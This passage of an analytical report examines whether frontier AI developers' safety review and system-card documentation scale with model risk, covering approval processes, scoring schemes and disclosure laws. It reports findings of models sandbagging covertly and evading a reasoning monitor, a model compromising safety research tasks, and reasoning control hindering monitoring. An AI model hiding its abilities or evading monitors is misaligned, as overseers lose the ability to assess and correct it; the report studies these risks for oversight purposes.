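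To its credit, OpenAI acted on a warning instead of waiting for a formal rating, and tightened security while the evidence was still incomplete. But OpenAI also decides when a rating becomes formal, even though it is the company that would have to halt. If it can complete the rating and the safeguards at the same time, the rule requiring a halt may never take effect.

### Formal and effective approval

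Level 3 means that someone senior had the opportunity to refuse. An executive who signs every report after five minutes gets the same score as one who spends a week reading a report and sends it back twice. Formal approval is therefore weak evidence of scrutiny, even when the chief executive signs.

The clearest sign that an approval process works is a refusal, after which the company drops the release or brings it back changed. Other signs can include conditions on the release (such as extra monitoring), delays while an approver asks for more evidence, and recorded dissent from members of an advisory body. The company may also restrict a release to fewer users or fewer abilities than its product team wanted.

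OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and Fortune reports that the company had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work with Astra to a small group of testers. It also added a monitor that can stop the model when it appears to be acting outside a user's instructions. OpenAI gave something up to take these steps, which makes them better evidence than a signature. But in its posts, OpenAI attributes them to the company as a whole, so we can't tell whether the advisory group insisted on them or the engineers proposed them before the group saw anything.

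Dissent is harder to observe because OpenAI has not promised to tell the public when leadership overrules the advisory group. The company promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning internally, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for sensitive material. The public gets the company's reasoning for a release, but might never hear about a disagreement that an employee could learn of.

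Another way to judge an approval is to look at the unfavorable findings the approvers accepted. In one test, OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. This weakens the approvers' other evidence, because a model that can hide its abilities undetected could also make capability tests look reassuring.

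OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it had found the problem mostly by instructing the model to evade monitors, and that Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions. It also said it would not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that the model's alignment carries over to new situations. This could become a real condition for releasing the next model, and if OpenAI refused a release on those grounds, that would be strong evidence that its approval process works. But OpenAI gave no figure for the limit, so outsiders couldn't tell if leadership later relaxed it.

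### The Mythos Preview decision

Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of the difference between formal and effective approval, because Anthropic decided not to make its most capable model generally available. Early in training, the model seemed likely to be very capable. This worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems. An early version passed, and staff began using it on 24 February 2026.

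Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic released it only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. Staff had been using versions of the model for six weeks when Anthropic published the system card on 7 April.

This is strong evidence of scrutiny by the standard of traces, because a company gave up general sales of its best model, at least for a time, after finding a specific danger. But the formal approval process did not require it. Anthropic states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and none of the policy's four thresholds covers cyberattacks. An outsider who read only the assessment under that policy would have expected a normal launch, because it concluded that catastrophic risks remained low and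 that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even with general release.

Anthropic therefore restricted the model at its own discretion, and it could decide differently next time. OpenAI's framework does have a cybersecurity threshold, and its definition of Critical resembles what Anthropic found. The same discovery at OpenAI would probably have raised the question of a Critical rating, which carries formal duties. Anthropic also writes that it restricted the model "largely" because of its hacking abilities, so it may have had other motives, such as a shortage of computing power, though the card does not mention any.

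The 24-hour review is better suited to comparing review with risk. Anthropic added it before the main test results were in, based on what it expected the model to be able to do, so using it avoids the circularity of comparing review with the final tier. However, the review lasted only one day, and passing it established little. Early internal versions took a few actions that Anthropic considered problematic, and after using the model internally, the company found faults in its own safety processes. It found some of these faults late in the evaluation, and they had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do.

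### When few refusals are a good sign

An approver may rarely refuse a release because staff fix the problems first. In such a process, a refusal would mean that the earlier steps had failed. If engineers know that the advisory group will ask about jailbreaks, they will look for jailbreaks before writing the report. OpenAI's framework encourages this, because staff start on safeguards early and the group can ask for more tests without rejecting the release. For example, staff found and countered new jailbreaks before Astra's launch.

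Outsiders can learn little from a run of approvals unless they know how many flawed proposals reached the approver. Suppose a careful approver receives well-prepared proposals and refuses 5% of them. The chance that it approves ten in a row is 0.95 to the power 10, or about 60%. An approver who never refuses would certainly approve all ten, so the record favours that explanation by only about 1.7 to 1. If the proposals were worse and a careful approver would refuse 30% of them, the chance of ten approvals in a row would fall to about 3%, and the same record would favour an approver who never refuses by 35 to 1.

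But early fixes don't prove that the approver contributed anything, because engineers might have made the same repairs out of professional pride or fear of bad publicity. Problems found close to the planned launch can help distinguish these explanations. If approval has real force, a serious finding or an important missing test at that stage should sometimes delay the launch. If approval is a formality, the launch will probably go ahead, and the system card will list the problem as a limitation.

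Astra is one such case, because OpenAI launched it before AISI had finished testing how the model might evade monitors. The approvers had OpenAI's own results on the same risk and may have considered them sufficient, so this case alone can't settle the question. The number of times the advisory group had sent reports back to staff would be more informative, and OpenAI could publish it without helping attackers.

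## What the published documents cover

Outsiders rarely learn what a developer's approvers read, so they have to judge the evidence for a release from what the company publishes, usually the system card. Length is the easiest thing to measure about a card.

### Why length misleads

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages. According to the table of contents, 54 cover catastrophic risks and cybersecurity, 56 cover general capabilities such as coding and reading charts, and 34 cover the model's welfare. Nine pages of the appendix report results from automated interviews about the model's welfare, while the section on chemical weapons takes up less than a page. A reader interested only in severe harm would miss little by skipping the appendix and most of the capabilities chapter.

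A short card can leave out information that the developer has published elsewhere. The October 2025 card for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, runs to about 39 pages. Anthropic put the benchmark results in a launch post and referred readers to the Sonnet 4.5 card for the methods behind several tests. Copying this material into the Haiku card would have made it longer without telling the public anything new.

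Companies also differ in how they split information about a release across documents. Anthropic covers its safeguards at length in Risk Reports and uses each model card to explain what a new model changes. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google published both a model card and a report under its safety framework, and *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which compares such documents, draws on both. A fair comparison would therefore include everything a company has published about a release, including passages in older documents that the model card points to.

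### A score for documentation depth

A better measure starts from a fixed list of subjects, chosen before the scorer reads any card. Ten subjects would cover most of what matters for severe harm: biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, harmful action by a misaligned model, deliberate underperformance on tests, evasion of monitoring, resistance to jailbreaks, outside testing, and the release decision.

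For each subject the scorer asks four questions and gives one point for each yes:

1. Coverage: does the developer report a finding, or state that it did not test?
2. Method: does it explain which version of the model it tested, on what tasks, and how it judged the results?
3. Checkability: could an outsider verify the result, by repeating the test or by reading an independent tester's own report?
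4. Limits: does the developer state what the evidence leaves out?

A card can therefore earn up to 40 points, however long it is.

The section on chemical risk in the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 has only two sentences. Anthropic writes that it did no dedicated red teaming for chemical weapons, in which people try to get dangerous help from the model. It adds that it continues to monitor for chemical risks and block "high-priority non-dual-use chemical weapons content".

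| Question | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1 | Anthropic states what it did not test |
| Method | 0 | It does not explain how the monitoring and blocking work, or how well |
| Checkability | 0 | Outsiders can't tell which requests count as "high-priority" |
| Limits | 1 | Anthropic discloses the missing red teaming |

The passage gets two points out of four, but the second is debatable because the same sentence earns both. If each sentence could earn only one point, the total would be one. Either rule works as long as the scorer applies it to every card.

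The same card covers biology better. Anthropic names five automated tests, says it ran them on several checkpoints and on a version without safeguards, and reports the highest score from each. It also discloses that it skipped expert red teaming and uplift trials because, it says, Sonnet 5 does not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. This earns points for coverage, method and limits. Checkability is doubtful because outsiders can't obtain the version without safeguards.

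However, the score has a ceiling. A trial with human participants and an automated quiz can both earn the point for method, so two cards could tie on biology even though one is based on far more work. It therefore helps to note the strongest kind of test next to the score.

Scorers will also disagree. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) rates Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on five indicators of how they report whether overseers can rely on a model's written reasoning. Two of its authors assigned the scores. They consulted outside researchers about them but did not have several people rate the documents independently, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have agreed. They also found that Anthropic defines some central terms differently from the other companies, so two developers could earn the same point for "method" despite having measured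 different things.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes a 2025 template by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. Experts from government, civil society and AI companies advised on the template, which includes worked examples so that outsiders can see whether a report has enough detail to judge the test's rigour. Scorers could use the template to decide what counts as a yes on method.

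The point for checkability is the hardest to earn, because a card can report a test in detail without revealing what result would have changed the developer's mind. For Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the biology teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz, who quotes these figures, agrees that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons, but asks what higher number would have put it there. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* makes the more general point that even a candid and detailed document may let readers trace the decision only partway. Under the tenth subject, a scorer should check specifically whether readers can trace the decision.

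### What large samples show about risk

Researchers have scored model documentation in bulk, though none of the samples was designed to measure risk. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) checked 100 Hugging Face model cards for eleven subjects, marking each subject as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing needs and evaluation metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially, and about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how the model works internally. A caption puts coverage of safety-critical subjects "often" below 50%, but interpretability is the only subject with a percentage that low in the text.

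Mamirov and colleagues then automated the scoring. Their program searches the web for a model's documentation, and three language models label each subject by majority vote. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. Leading developers such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The biggest gap was deception, which is worth 4 points per model. The 50 models lost 148 of the 200 possible points there, or 74%.

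The weights make the total scores less useful for judging how well developers document severe harms. Out of 100 points, weapons of mass destruction and cyber risk count for 5 each, jailbreaks and deception for 4 each, and documentation of the training dataset for 7. A developer could leave out all four risk topics and still score 82, which is higher than the leading companies scored.

The study does not measure how dangerous each model is. The leading companies build riskier models and document them more fully, but they also have more staff to write documents. The pipeline would be more informative if someone ran it on every release from one company, checked a sample by hand, and then compared the scores with an independent capability index. The hand check could catch mistakes that the three language models share, which a majority vote would not correct.

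*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared models' documentation with their download counts. It counted safety-related keywords in the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of the keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to contain few.

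Downloads measure reach, so this is some evidence that developers do not document a model more because more people use it, but it is not evidence about capability. All 500 models were also popular, so there were no obscure models to compare them with. A keyword count also treats a disclaimer about biological weapons the same as a report of a trial. Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections consist of general warnings not based on any test.

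Pooling developers can also hide a pattern within each of them. Suppose one developer has models with 1 million and 2 million downloads, whose cards contain 20 and 24 keywords. Another has models with 3 million and 4 million downloads, whose cards contain 18 and 22 keywords. Within each developer, the model with a million more downloads has four more keywords, yet a straight line fitted to all four models is flat. The statistical model of review intensity therefore gives each developer its own starting level.

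A third index, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, tracks developers over time. *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that average transparency on the index had fallen as commercial stakes rose. This is consistent with competition reducing disclosure. But the index averages dozens of indicators, and developers were most secretive about training data and computing, so the average could fall even if reporting on dangerous capabilities improved.

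### Where a developer puts the bad news

None of these scores would show whether a reader has to search for the most serious finding. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, checked for this by closely reading the Fable 5 card and comparing it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says the card reports safety regressions, but inconspicuously, beneath a reassuring headline. The researchers found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and consider the problem industry-wide.

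Their clearest example comes from AISI, which found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic's opening summary omits this finding and describes the model's alignment as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly behind Mythos Preview's. The section on AISI's alignment tests begins on page 129.

The other two examples are weaker. Simula notes a decline in how the model handles self-harm, but the opening summary also reports "some regressions" there and says that changes to the instructions on Anthropic's own website had largely fixed them. Simula also found the model and its safeguards less effective against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the model reads. The summary reports the best result yet on an outside benchmark for such attacks, alongside coding and computer-use scores between those of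 two earlier models. Both accounts may be accurate, because a model can set a record on one test and score below an earlier model on another.

At least one headline rating was wrong in the other direction, making the company seem more worried than it was. On 25 June, 16 days after the launch, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary's rating of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed section. Scorers should record the date of the version they read and check the summary against the body.

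Simula also criticises Anthropic for reporting results that are hard to check. Some of the strongest benchmark results depend on Anthropic's internal testing tools, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and judged that Anthropic gave more information than either on comparisons with other models and on contamination (test answers appearing in the training data). But it found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

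Publication can still change what a company does. The original card disclosed a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced work without notifying the user. Within two days, Anthropic had rewritten the relevant parts of the card and replaced the safeguard with one that sends such requests to an Opus model.

The centre studied one high-risk card in depth, along with cards from other dates and companies, so its work can't establish whether bad news appears later in the document as risk rises. A scorer could test that by adding a fifth question about whether each card's opening summary includes the most serious finding. Answers for a dozen releases from one developer would be more informative than another page count.

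### Card length over time and with risk

Claude cards are still a useful example of how time and risk get confused. In the table, "about" means the last section in the table of contents begins on that page, so the document may be slightly longer. The length of the Opus 4.6 card comes from *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), a short summary on a personal website.

| Card | Date | Anthropic's rating | Pages | Pages on catastrophic risk and cybersecurity |
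|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | ASL-2 | About 39 | 4 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | ASL-3 | 212 | Not counted |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Treated as able to help with known weapons | 319 | 54 |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | Same | About 145 | 25 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Same | About 193 | 39 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Same | About 210 | 45 |

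Across the first three rows, the page count rises from 39 to 319 in eight months. Each of those models was also more capable than the one before, so we can't separate the effect of time from that of risk using these rows.

The June pair comes closer to isolating the effect of risk, because the two cards came out only three weeks apart. Fable 5 was Anthropic's most capable model, and Sonnet 5 was much less capable. The Fable 5 card has more than twice as many pages overall and more than twice as many on severe risks, but severe risks take up about 17% of each card. Anthropic wrote more about nearly everything for Fable 5, including coding skill, so part of the difference may reflect the model's novelty or commercial importance.

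The last four cards appeared within 12 weeks, and Anthropic gave all four models the same rating for known weapons, but the longest card is more than twice as long as the shortest. Among these models, the number of pages on severe risks rises with capability from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5 to Fable 5, then falls for Fable 5.1, which is more capable than Fable 5.

The Fable 5.1 card is probably shorter because the model resembled its predecessor and staff had less to explain. Most of the reduction came from the alignment chapter, which went from 119 pages to 49, while pages on severe risks fell by only nine. Cards may also be getting shorter over time, since the Opus 5 card is shorter than the one for Opus 4.6, a less capable model released five months earlier.

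Some of the missing material seems to be outside evidence, though. The table of contents for Fable 5 lists four passages on AISI's work, and the one for Opus 5 lists two. The one for Fable 5.1 lists outside testing but does not name AISI, which fits Ticong's report that the institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. The Fable 5 card also has seven pages on whether overseers can rely on the model's written reasoning, including findings from AISI, while the 5.1 card has a three-page section on how well the model can control that reasoning. Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1 among its most capable models at controlling its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Under the scoring method above, a card could lose points on checkability for leaving out outside evidence, even if every remaining page were excellent.

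OpenAI's reporting on the same subject moved in the opposite direction. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first in a standard release to report how much reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor. OpenAI disclosed more for Astra and reported that monitoring worked notably less well. OpenAI may have documented more because the risk was greater, but Google DeepMind also published detailed results of this kind for Gemini 4 Argon, so the whole industry may have started reporting the subject in 2026.

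### Missing and late cards

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, in late March and called that first version experimental. It published a model card about three weeks later.

OpenAI justifies the missing card on grounds of proportionality. A thinner record may be reasonable for a model that is less capable than others the company has already documented, and a comparison of documentation with risk would count the missing card as evidence that documentation increases with risk. But readers have to trust OpenAI that the model was less capable, when a page of test results would have let them check.

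Google's reason is harder to reconcile with proportionality because it concerns the status of the release, while the risk depends on what the model can do and who can use it. People were already using Google's strongest model during those weeks. If an experimental label delays publication of the record, the public will have the least information about a frontier model just after its release.

A comparison should score a missing card as zero, because excluding the release would remove the thinnest documentation from the data. A late card needs two scores, one for launch day and one for the day it was published, plus the number of days between them. The later score shows how much the company eventually disclosed, but only the launch-day score shows what users and outside researchers could know at launch.

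Anthropic has since published more than OpenAI did for GPT-4.1. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic wrote that it publishes a card with each "major" release, but it left out the word "major" in the July card for Opus 5. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) links to cards for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and even the small Haiku 5.5, released in October. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic ran only automated tests of chemical and biological risk, explaining that the model was not at the frontier. OpenAI had given the same kind of reason, but Anthropic published test results to support it.

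Chae and colleagues explain that California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act now also require developers to disclose safety risks, mainly for models trained with more than 10^26 and 10^25 computing operations respectively. The amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to danger. A company could train a smaller model that is unusually good at biology and stay below both thresholds, and it would again decide for itself whether to publish a card.

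## Which records are public, and how disclosure biases the comparison

Most of what outsiders know about a review comes from the company that carried it out. Testers, regulators and journalists supply the rest, and each has reasons to publish some facts and not others. Even a complete collection of the available figures on testing time is therefore a sample that these sources selected. In that sample, review intensity can appear to rise with risk when it is actually flat, or to fall when it is rising.

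### Who controls each record

Developers decide what to disclose in their system cards, risk reports and launch posts, and when to disclose it. In an update shortly before Astra's launch, OpenAI left the details of its tests to the system card. It also wrote that, based on tests it ran after the Hugging Face break-in, the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the break-in. That may well be true, but nobody else can check because OpenAI holds both the safeguards and the test results.

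Testers have at least partial control over their own reports. These reports are often the best source on how long testers had access and what they left unfinished, because testers want readers to know what limited their conclusions. But outside testers do not always write the report. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a table of what developers disclose about such tests, describes one arrangement that appears to be Google DeepMind's, since it involves Critical Capability Levels. The testers chose their own methods and committed varying amounts of time. They gave their analyses and raw data to the developer, whose experts rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. Such a report should count as the developer's record, even though independent people did the testing.

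A developer also writes its own legal filings, but the law determines some of what they contain. Filings can include facts missing from a system card. For example, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met its research threshold.

Companies don't control leaks, but leakers choose what to reveal and journalists choose what to print. The law also affects who is willing to talk. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an amendment to the state's AI bill removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. An outside tester on contract may know better than anyone that a deadline was too short, but has less protection than an employee who complains about it.

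News articles and indexes such as miclchen's often repeat a card's figures. If a card, an index and an article all give the same number of days, an outsider may still have only one source.

### What developers must report by law

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the EU's code is based on the AI Act, and that the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

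| Document | Who can read it | What it has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| California transparency report | The public | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement |
| California internal-use summary | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from a company's own use of its models |
| New York transparency report, from 2027 | The public | Same as California's |
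| New York internal-use summary, from 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Same as California's |
| EU Model Report | The EU's AI Office | Test results, resources given to testers and the reasons for going ahead |
| EU public summary | The public, where necessary | High-level results and safeguards |

New York's law uses the same training-compute threshold as California's, and under both laws only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to summarise their risk assessments. Under California's law, a system card counts as a transparency report if it contains the required information (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

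Neither law requires outside testing, sets a minimum time for it or requires developers to report how long any testing lasted. A developer could describe the extent of outsiders' involvement by naming two organisations and the subjects they covered, or by stating that no outsiders took part. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer that doesn't publish testing times has made no statement about them.

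The public report is due when a company deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, and neither does use by the company's own staff. A model like Anthropic's Model 2 therefore needs no public report while it stays inside the company. For internal use, a large developer sends California a confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The California Legislature considered making these assessments public before amending the bill, and the state's public records law does not apply to them.

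New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than California's law in a few places. Developers must describe their safety frameworks "in detail", get the new office's agreement on the schedule for internal-use summaries, and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. None of these provisions requires them to report testing time. But the office can make rules, and from 2028 its annual report can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could publish combined figures on testing if it collected them.

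Developers who sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) recognise that the degree of scrutiny, and in particular the detail of the documentation, should be proportionate to the risk. They have therefore endorsed proportional review as a principle, as well as claiming to practise it. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page lists the signatories.

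The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each major risk, and to give them adequate access, information, time and other resources. A company can skip this if it searched early and found nobody suitable, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The second exception applies only if the new model scores no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not add to the risk, and the company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.

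Of the documents these rules require, the Model Report comes closest to a record of review intensity. It describes the access and other resources that internal teams and outside evaluators received, and the Code's list of adequate resources includes time, staffing and computing budgets. It also contains at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer has to explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. Officials at the AI Office could therefore estimate time, outside access and approval for each release, although a developer might describe its resources without stating the hours spent.

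The AI Office receives this report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. It normally arrives by launch day, but the office may let a company acting in good faith delay it by up to 15 business days. In the meantime, the company must send an interim report covering its reasons for going ahead and any important changes in the risk landscape. The interim report need not include the documentation of the tests, so even the regulator may not get it until three weeks after the release.

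In the EU, the public gets a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and the developer can remove sensitive material. A similarly safe model needs no public summary. California requires developers to inform the public, while the EU requires them to inform regulators, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The US federal testing framework is more secret than either, since the White House has shown it only to selected companies (Stan, *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, 2026).

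The exemption for similarly safe models can distort a comparison that uses public documents. Suppose a developer reviews three low-risk models for 2, 6 and 10 days, and the 2-day review was for a minor update that needs no summary. The average for low-risk models with published summaries is then 8 days, while the average for all three is 6. If high-risk models get 12 days, the true ratio of high-risk to low-risk review time is 2 to 1, but outsiders would calculate 1.5 to 1. The exemption makes the developer's reviews look less proportionate to risk than they are.

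### How gaps in the record shift the result

A developer has the most reason to publish a testing time when it looks good. If it leaves out short times at every risk level, all the averages rise and the comparison may still be roughly right. If it leaves them out only for riskier models, where critics would object most, only the high-risk average rises, which creates a spurious positive slope between risk and testing time.

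There is some evidence that developers don't disclose only flattering details about their testing. Anthropic's system cards disclosed that AISI had just three working days with Opus 4.6 and that Sonnet 4.5 was tested at short notice. But miclchen found many other models that outsiders had tested before release for an undisclosed time, and readers can't tell whether those times were shorter.

Testers have the opposite incentive from developers. A tester who had too little time wants readers to know it, because that explains the limits of the findings. METR, for example, wrote that it had worked on o3 for "only three weeks". The testing times that testers report may therefore skew toward short, and those that developers report toward long. If the figures for low-risk models come from developers and those for high-risk models from testers, review can appear to decrease as risk rises even when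 the only difference is who reported it.

The same kind of selection can affect test results. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders with stable access to a model can repeat its developer's tests, which prevents the developer from publishing only its best runs. Outsiders can't do this if the model changes or disappears after a few months.

Developers can have reason to publish less about a model because it is dangerous. OpenAI publishes a summary of its internal Safeguards Report but keeps the full version private, since a detailed account of the safeguards could help someone get past them. California lets developers redact documents to protect public safety, cybersecurity, national security or trade secrets. Developers have more to withhold about riskier models, which biases the slope of documentation against risk downward.

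Withholding details about dangerous subjects can reverse a ranking. Suppose that on the 40-point score for documentation depth, a low-risk card earns 30 points and a high-risk card would earn 34. If the developer withholds the method and the means of checking for three dangerous subjects, the high-risk card loses six points and falls to 28. OpenAI has promised to publish more about safeguards for models past the High threshold, which would raise the scores of riskier models. Readers can't tell from a score which effect is larger.

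California requires a developer to describe what kind of material it redacted and why, as far as it can do so safely, and to keep the full text for five years. A scorer could use these descriptions to separate subjects that a developer withheld from subjects it never examined. But a developer that leaves a test out of its summary may not have to label the omission as a redaction. Developers also decide for themselves what counts as a trade secret. A bill that Senator Gounardes introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026) would bring in independent verifiers. Under the New York State Assembly's text, they would check whether redactions comply with the law and whether a company's public statements on risk are inconsistent with the verifiers' findings.

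Partial figures make a review look smaller than it was if they are read as totals. For example, OpenAI's count of GPU-hours covers only one portion of Astra's attack testing. Because Astra was the riskier model, treating that count as a total would make review intensity falsely appear to fall as risk rises. The same mistake with a low-risk model would make intensity falsely appear to rise with risk. Partial figures can safely be used as minimums.

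Leaks mostly lower the estimated slope. Journalists are more interested in a powerful new model than in a minor update, and testers who had plenty of time have no reason to contact them. The 2025 report about OpenAI's testing appeared just as the company was preparing a major release. Nobody has published a comparable account of how long testers had with a small, harmless model, though they could have had just as little time.

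Leaked deadlines also tend to be the shortest that any tester had, and the shortest deadline tends to be shorter when there are more testers. If each tester's time is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20 days, the shortest time will average 20 days divided by one more than the number of testers, which is 5 days for three testers and 2 days for nine. If a developer brought in three times as many testers for a dangerous model, headlines would then report a shorter deadline, even though each tester got the same time on average and the model got three times as much outside testing.

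Edits after launch change the documentation score, and they probably favour important models. OpenAI revised Astra's card on 9, 22 and 29 September 2026 and listed the changes at the top. On 9 September it clarified which alignment tests it had built after training and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. It also removed a plot it thought confusing and added examples of the model's reasoning. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding a mistake in the test setup.

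Scoring the card on 3 September and scoring it a month later could give different totals for the limits of the evidence, even though the review before launch was the same. The card was also longer by then, partly because OpenAI had added appendices on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and an agent product called dots. If companies keep improving the cards of their leading models but not those of minor models, someone who scores them all today will find a positive slope that did not exist on launch day.

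Astra's card also contains scores for earlier models, and OpenAI warns that these may come from later versions and differ from the scores it published at launch. An outsider who takes GPT-5.6's scores from Astra's card may therefore be using results that nobody had when OpenAI approved GPT-5.6.

New disclosure laws can make developers appear to document riskier models more fully because of the risk, when they are actually meeting a legal deadline. Capability has grown with time, and so has the list of facts that developers must disclose. If a company adds a section on outside evaluators to every card because California requires one, its later and riskier models will have fuller cards than its older ones. A date term in the statistical model can correct for this only if the law affects all releases equally, but these laws apply above a level of training compute that more capable models are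 more likely to exceed. Some of the rise in documentation would then be real, but it would be caused by the law rather than the company's own judgement of risk.

The upward and downward biases do not cancel out, because missing short times distort the comparison of testing time, while redactions distort the comparison of documents. Even with a perfect record of every review, an outsider's comparison would still be circular, because the risk tiers depend on the review.

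### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have a well-known argument for treating a missing figure as a bad one. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, both developed it in 1981. If a seller knows how good a product is and can prove it at no cost, buyers who understand this will assume the worst about anything the seller withholds.

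Suppose, for example, that six developers each released one model, and the models were tested for 3, 5, 8, 10, 14 and 20 days. Readers know these six testing times but not which model each belongs to, and every developer wants its review to look long.

1. If nobody publishes, readers assume the average of 10 days for every model. The developers with 14 and 20 days look worse than they should, so they publish.
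2. Readers now know that the silent models had 3, 5, 8 or 10 days, an average of 6.5. The developers with 8 and 10 days gain by publishing.
3. The two silent models now average 4 days, so the developer with 5 days publishes.
4. Only the model with 3 days is left, and its developer's silence reveals the number.

On this argument, an outsider could assume the shortest plausible review time wherever a record is missing. If the missing records were mostly for riskier models, that would be strong evidence that review has become less thorough.

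The argument depends on readers knowing that the developer has a number to publish. Ronald Dye analyzed the case where they don't know this in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If we add six releases to the example whose true testing times also average 10 days but were never recorded, readers can't tell their developers from the ones that are hiding their times.

The developers with 14 and 20 days still publish. The ten silent models then average 8.6 days, so the developer with 10 days publishes too. That lowers the average of the remaining nine to about 8.4, and disclosure stops there because the developers with 8, 5 and 3 days all look better if they stay silent. Readers who assume the average are too generous to these three, crediting even the model with 3 days of testing with 8.4. Assuming the worst would be unfair to the other six silent developers, which have nothing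 to hide.

Which of these arguments fits AI developers depends on the measure. A company may have no total for staff hours to disclose, because the same people test several models at once and nobody logs which release each hour was spent on. It may also not know how long outside testers worked. In the arrangement that the Future of Life Institute describes, the developer does not log or keep testers' inputs and outputs, which protects the testers' methods but removes one way of working out how long they spent.

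A developer has to give testers access and usually has to end that access, so it should know both dates. Not disclosing the access window is therefore more suspicious than not disclosing staff hours. A confidentiality agreement might explain the omission, or the developer may not want rivals to learn how far ahead of a launch its models are ready.

The EU's confidential reports could make public silence more informative. A signatory that carries out a full assessment has to describe the resources it gave its testers, so readers know it has some record of them. If it then publishes nothing about testing time, readers have less reason to think it lacks the information, as Dye's explanation would suggest, and more reason to think the information is unfavorable, as Grossman and Milgrom argue. But the record may be only a general description, with no figure the company could publish.

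There are other reasons not to assume that an undisclosed review time was short. Developers feel pressure to publish review times only if customers, investors or regulators think worse of them for staying silent, and most people who use a chatbot will never look up how long it was tested. A developer might also withhold an unusually long review time, because a long review can indicate a problem. Astra's review became longer partly because OpenAI could not rule out a Critical capability, and a company in that position might prefer not to draw attention to the delay.

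### A false rise of 30%

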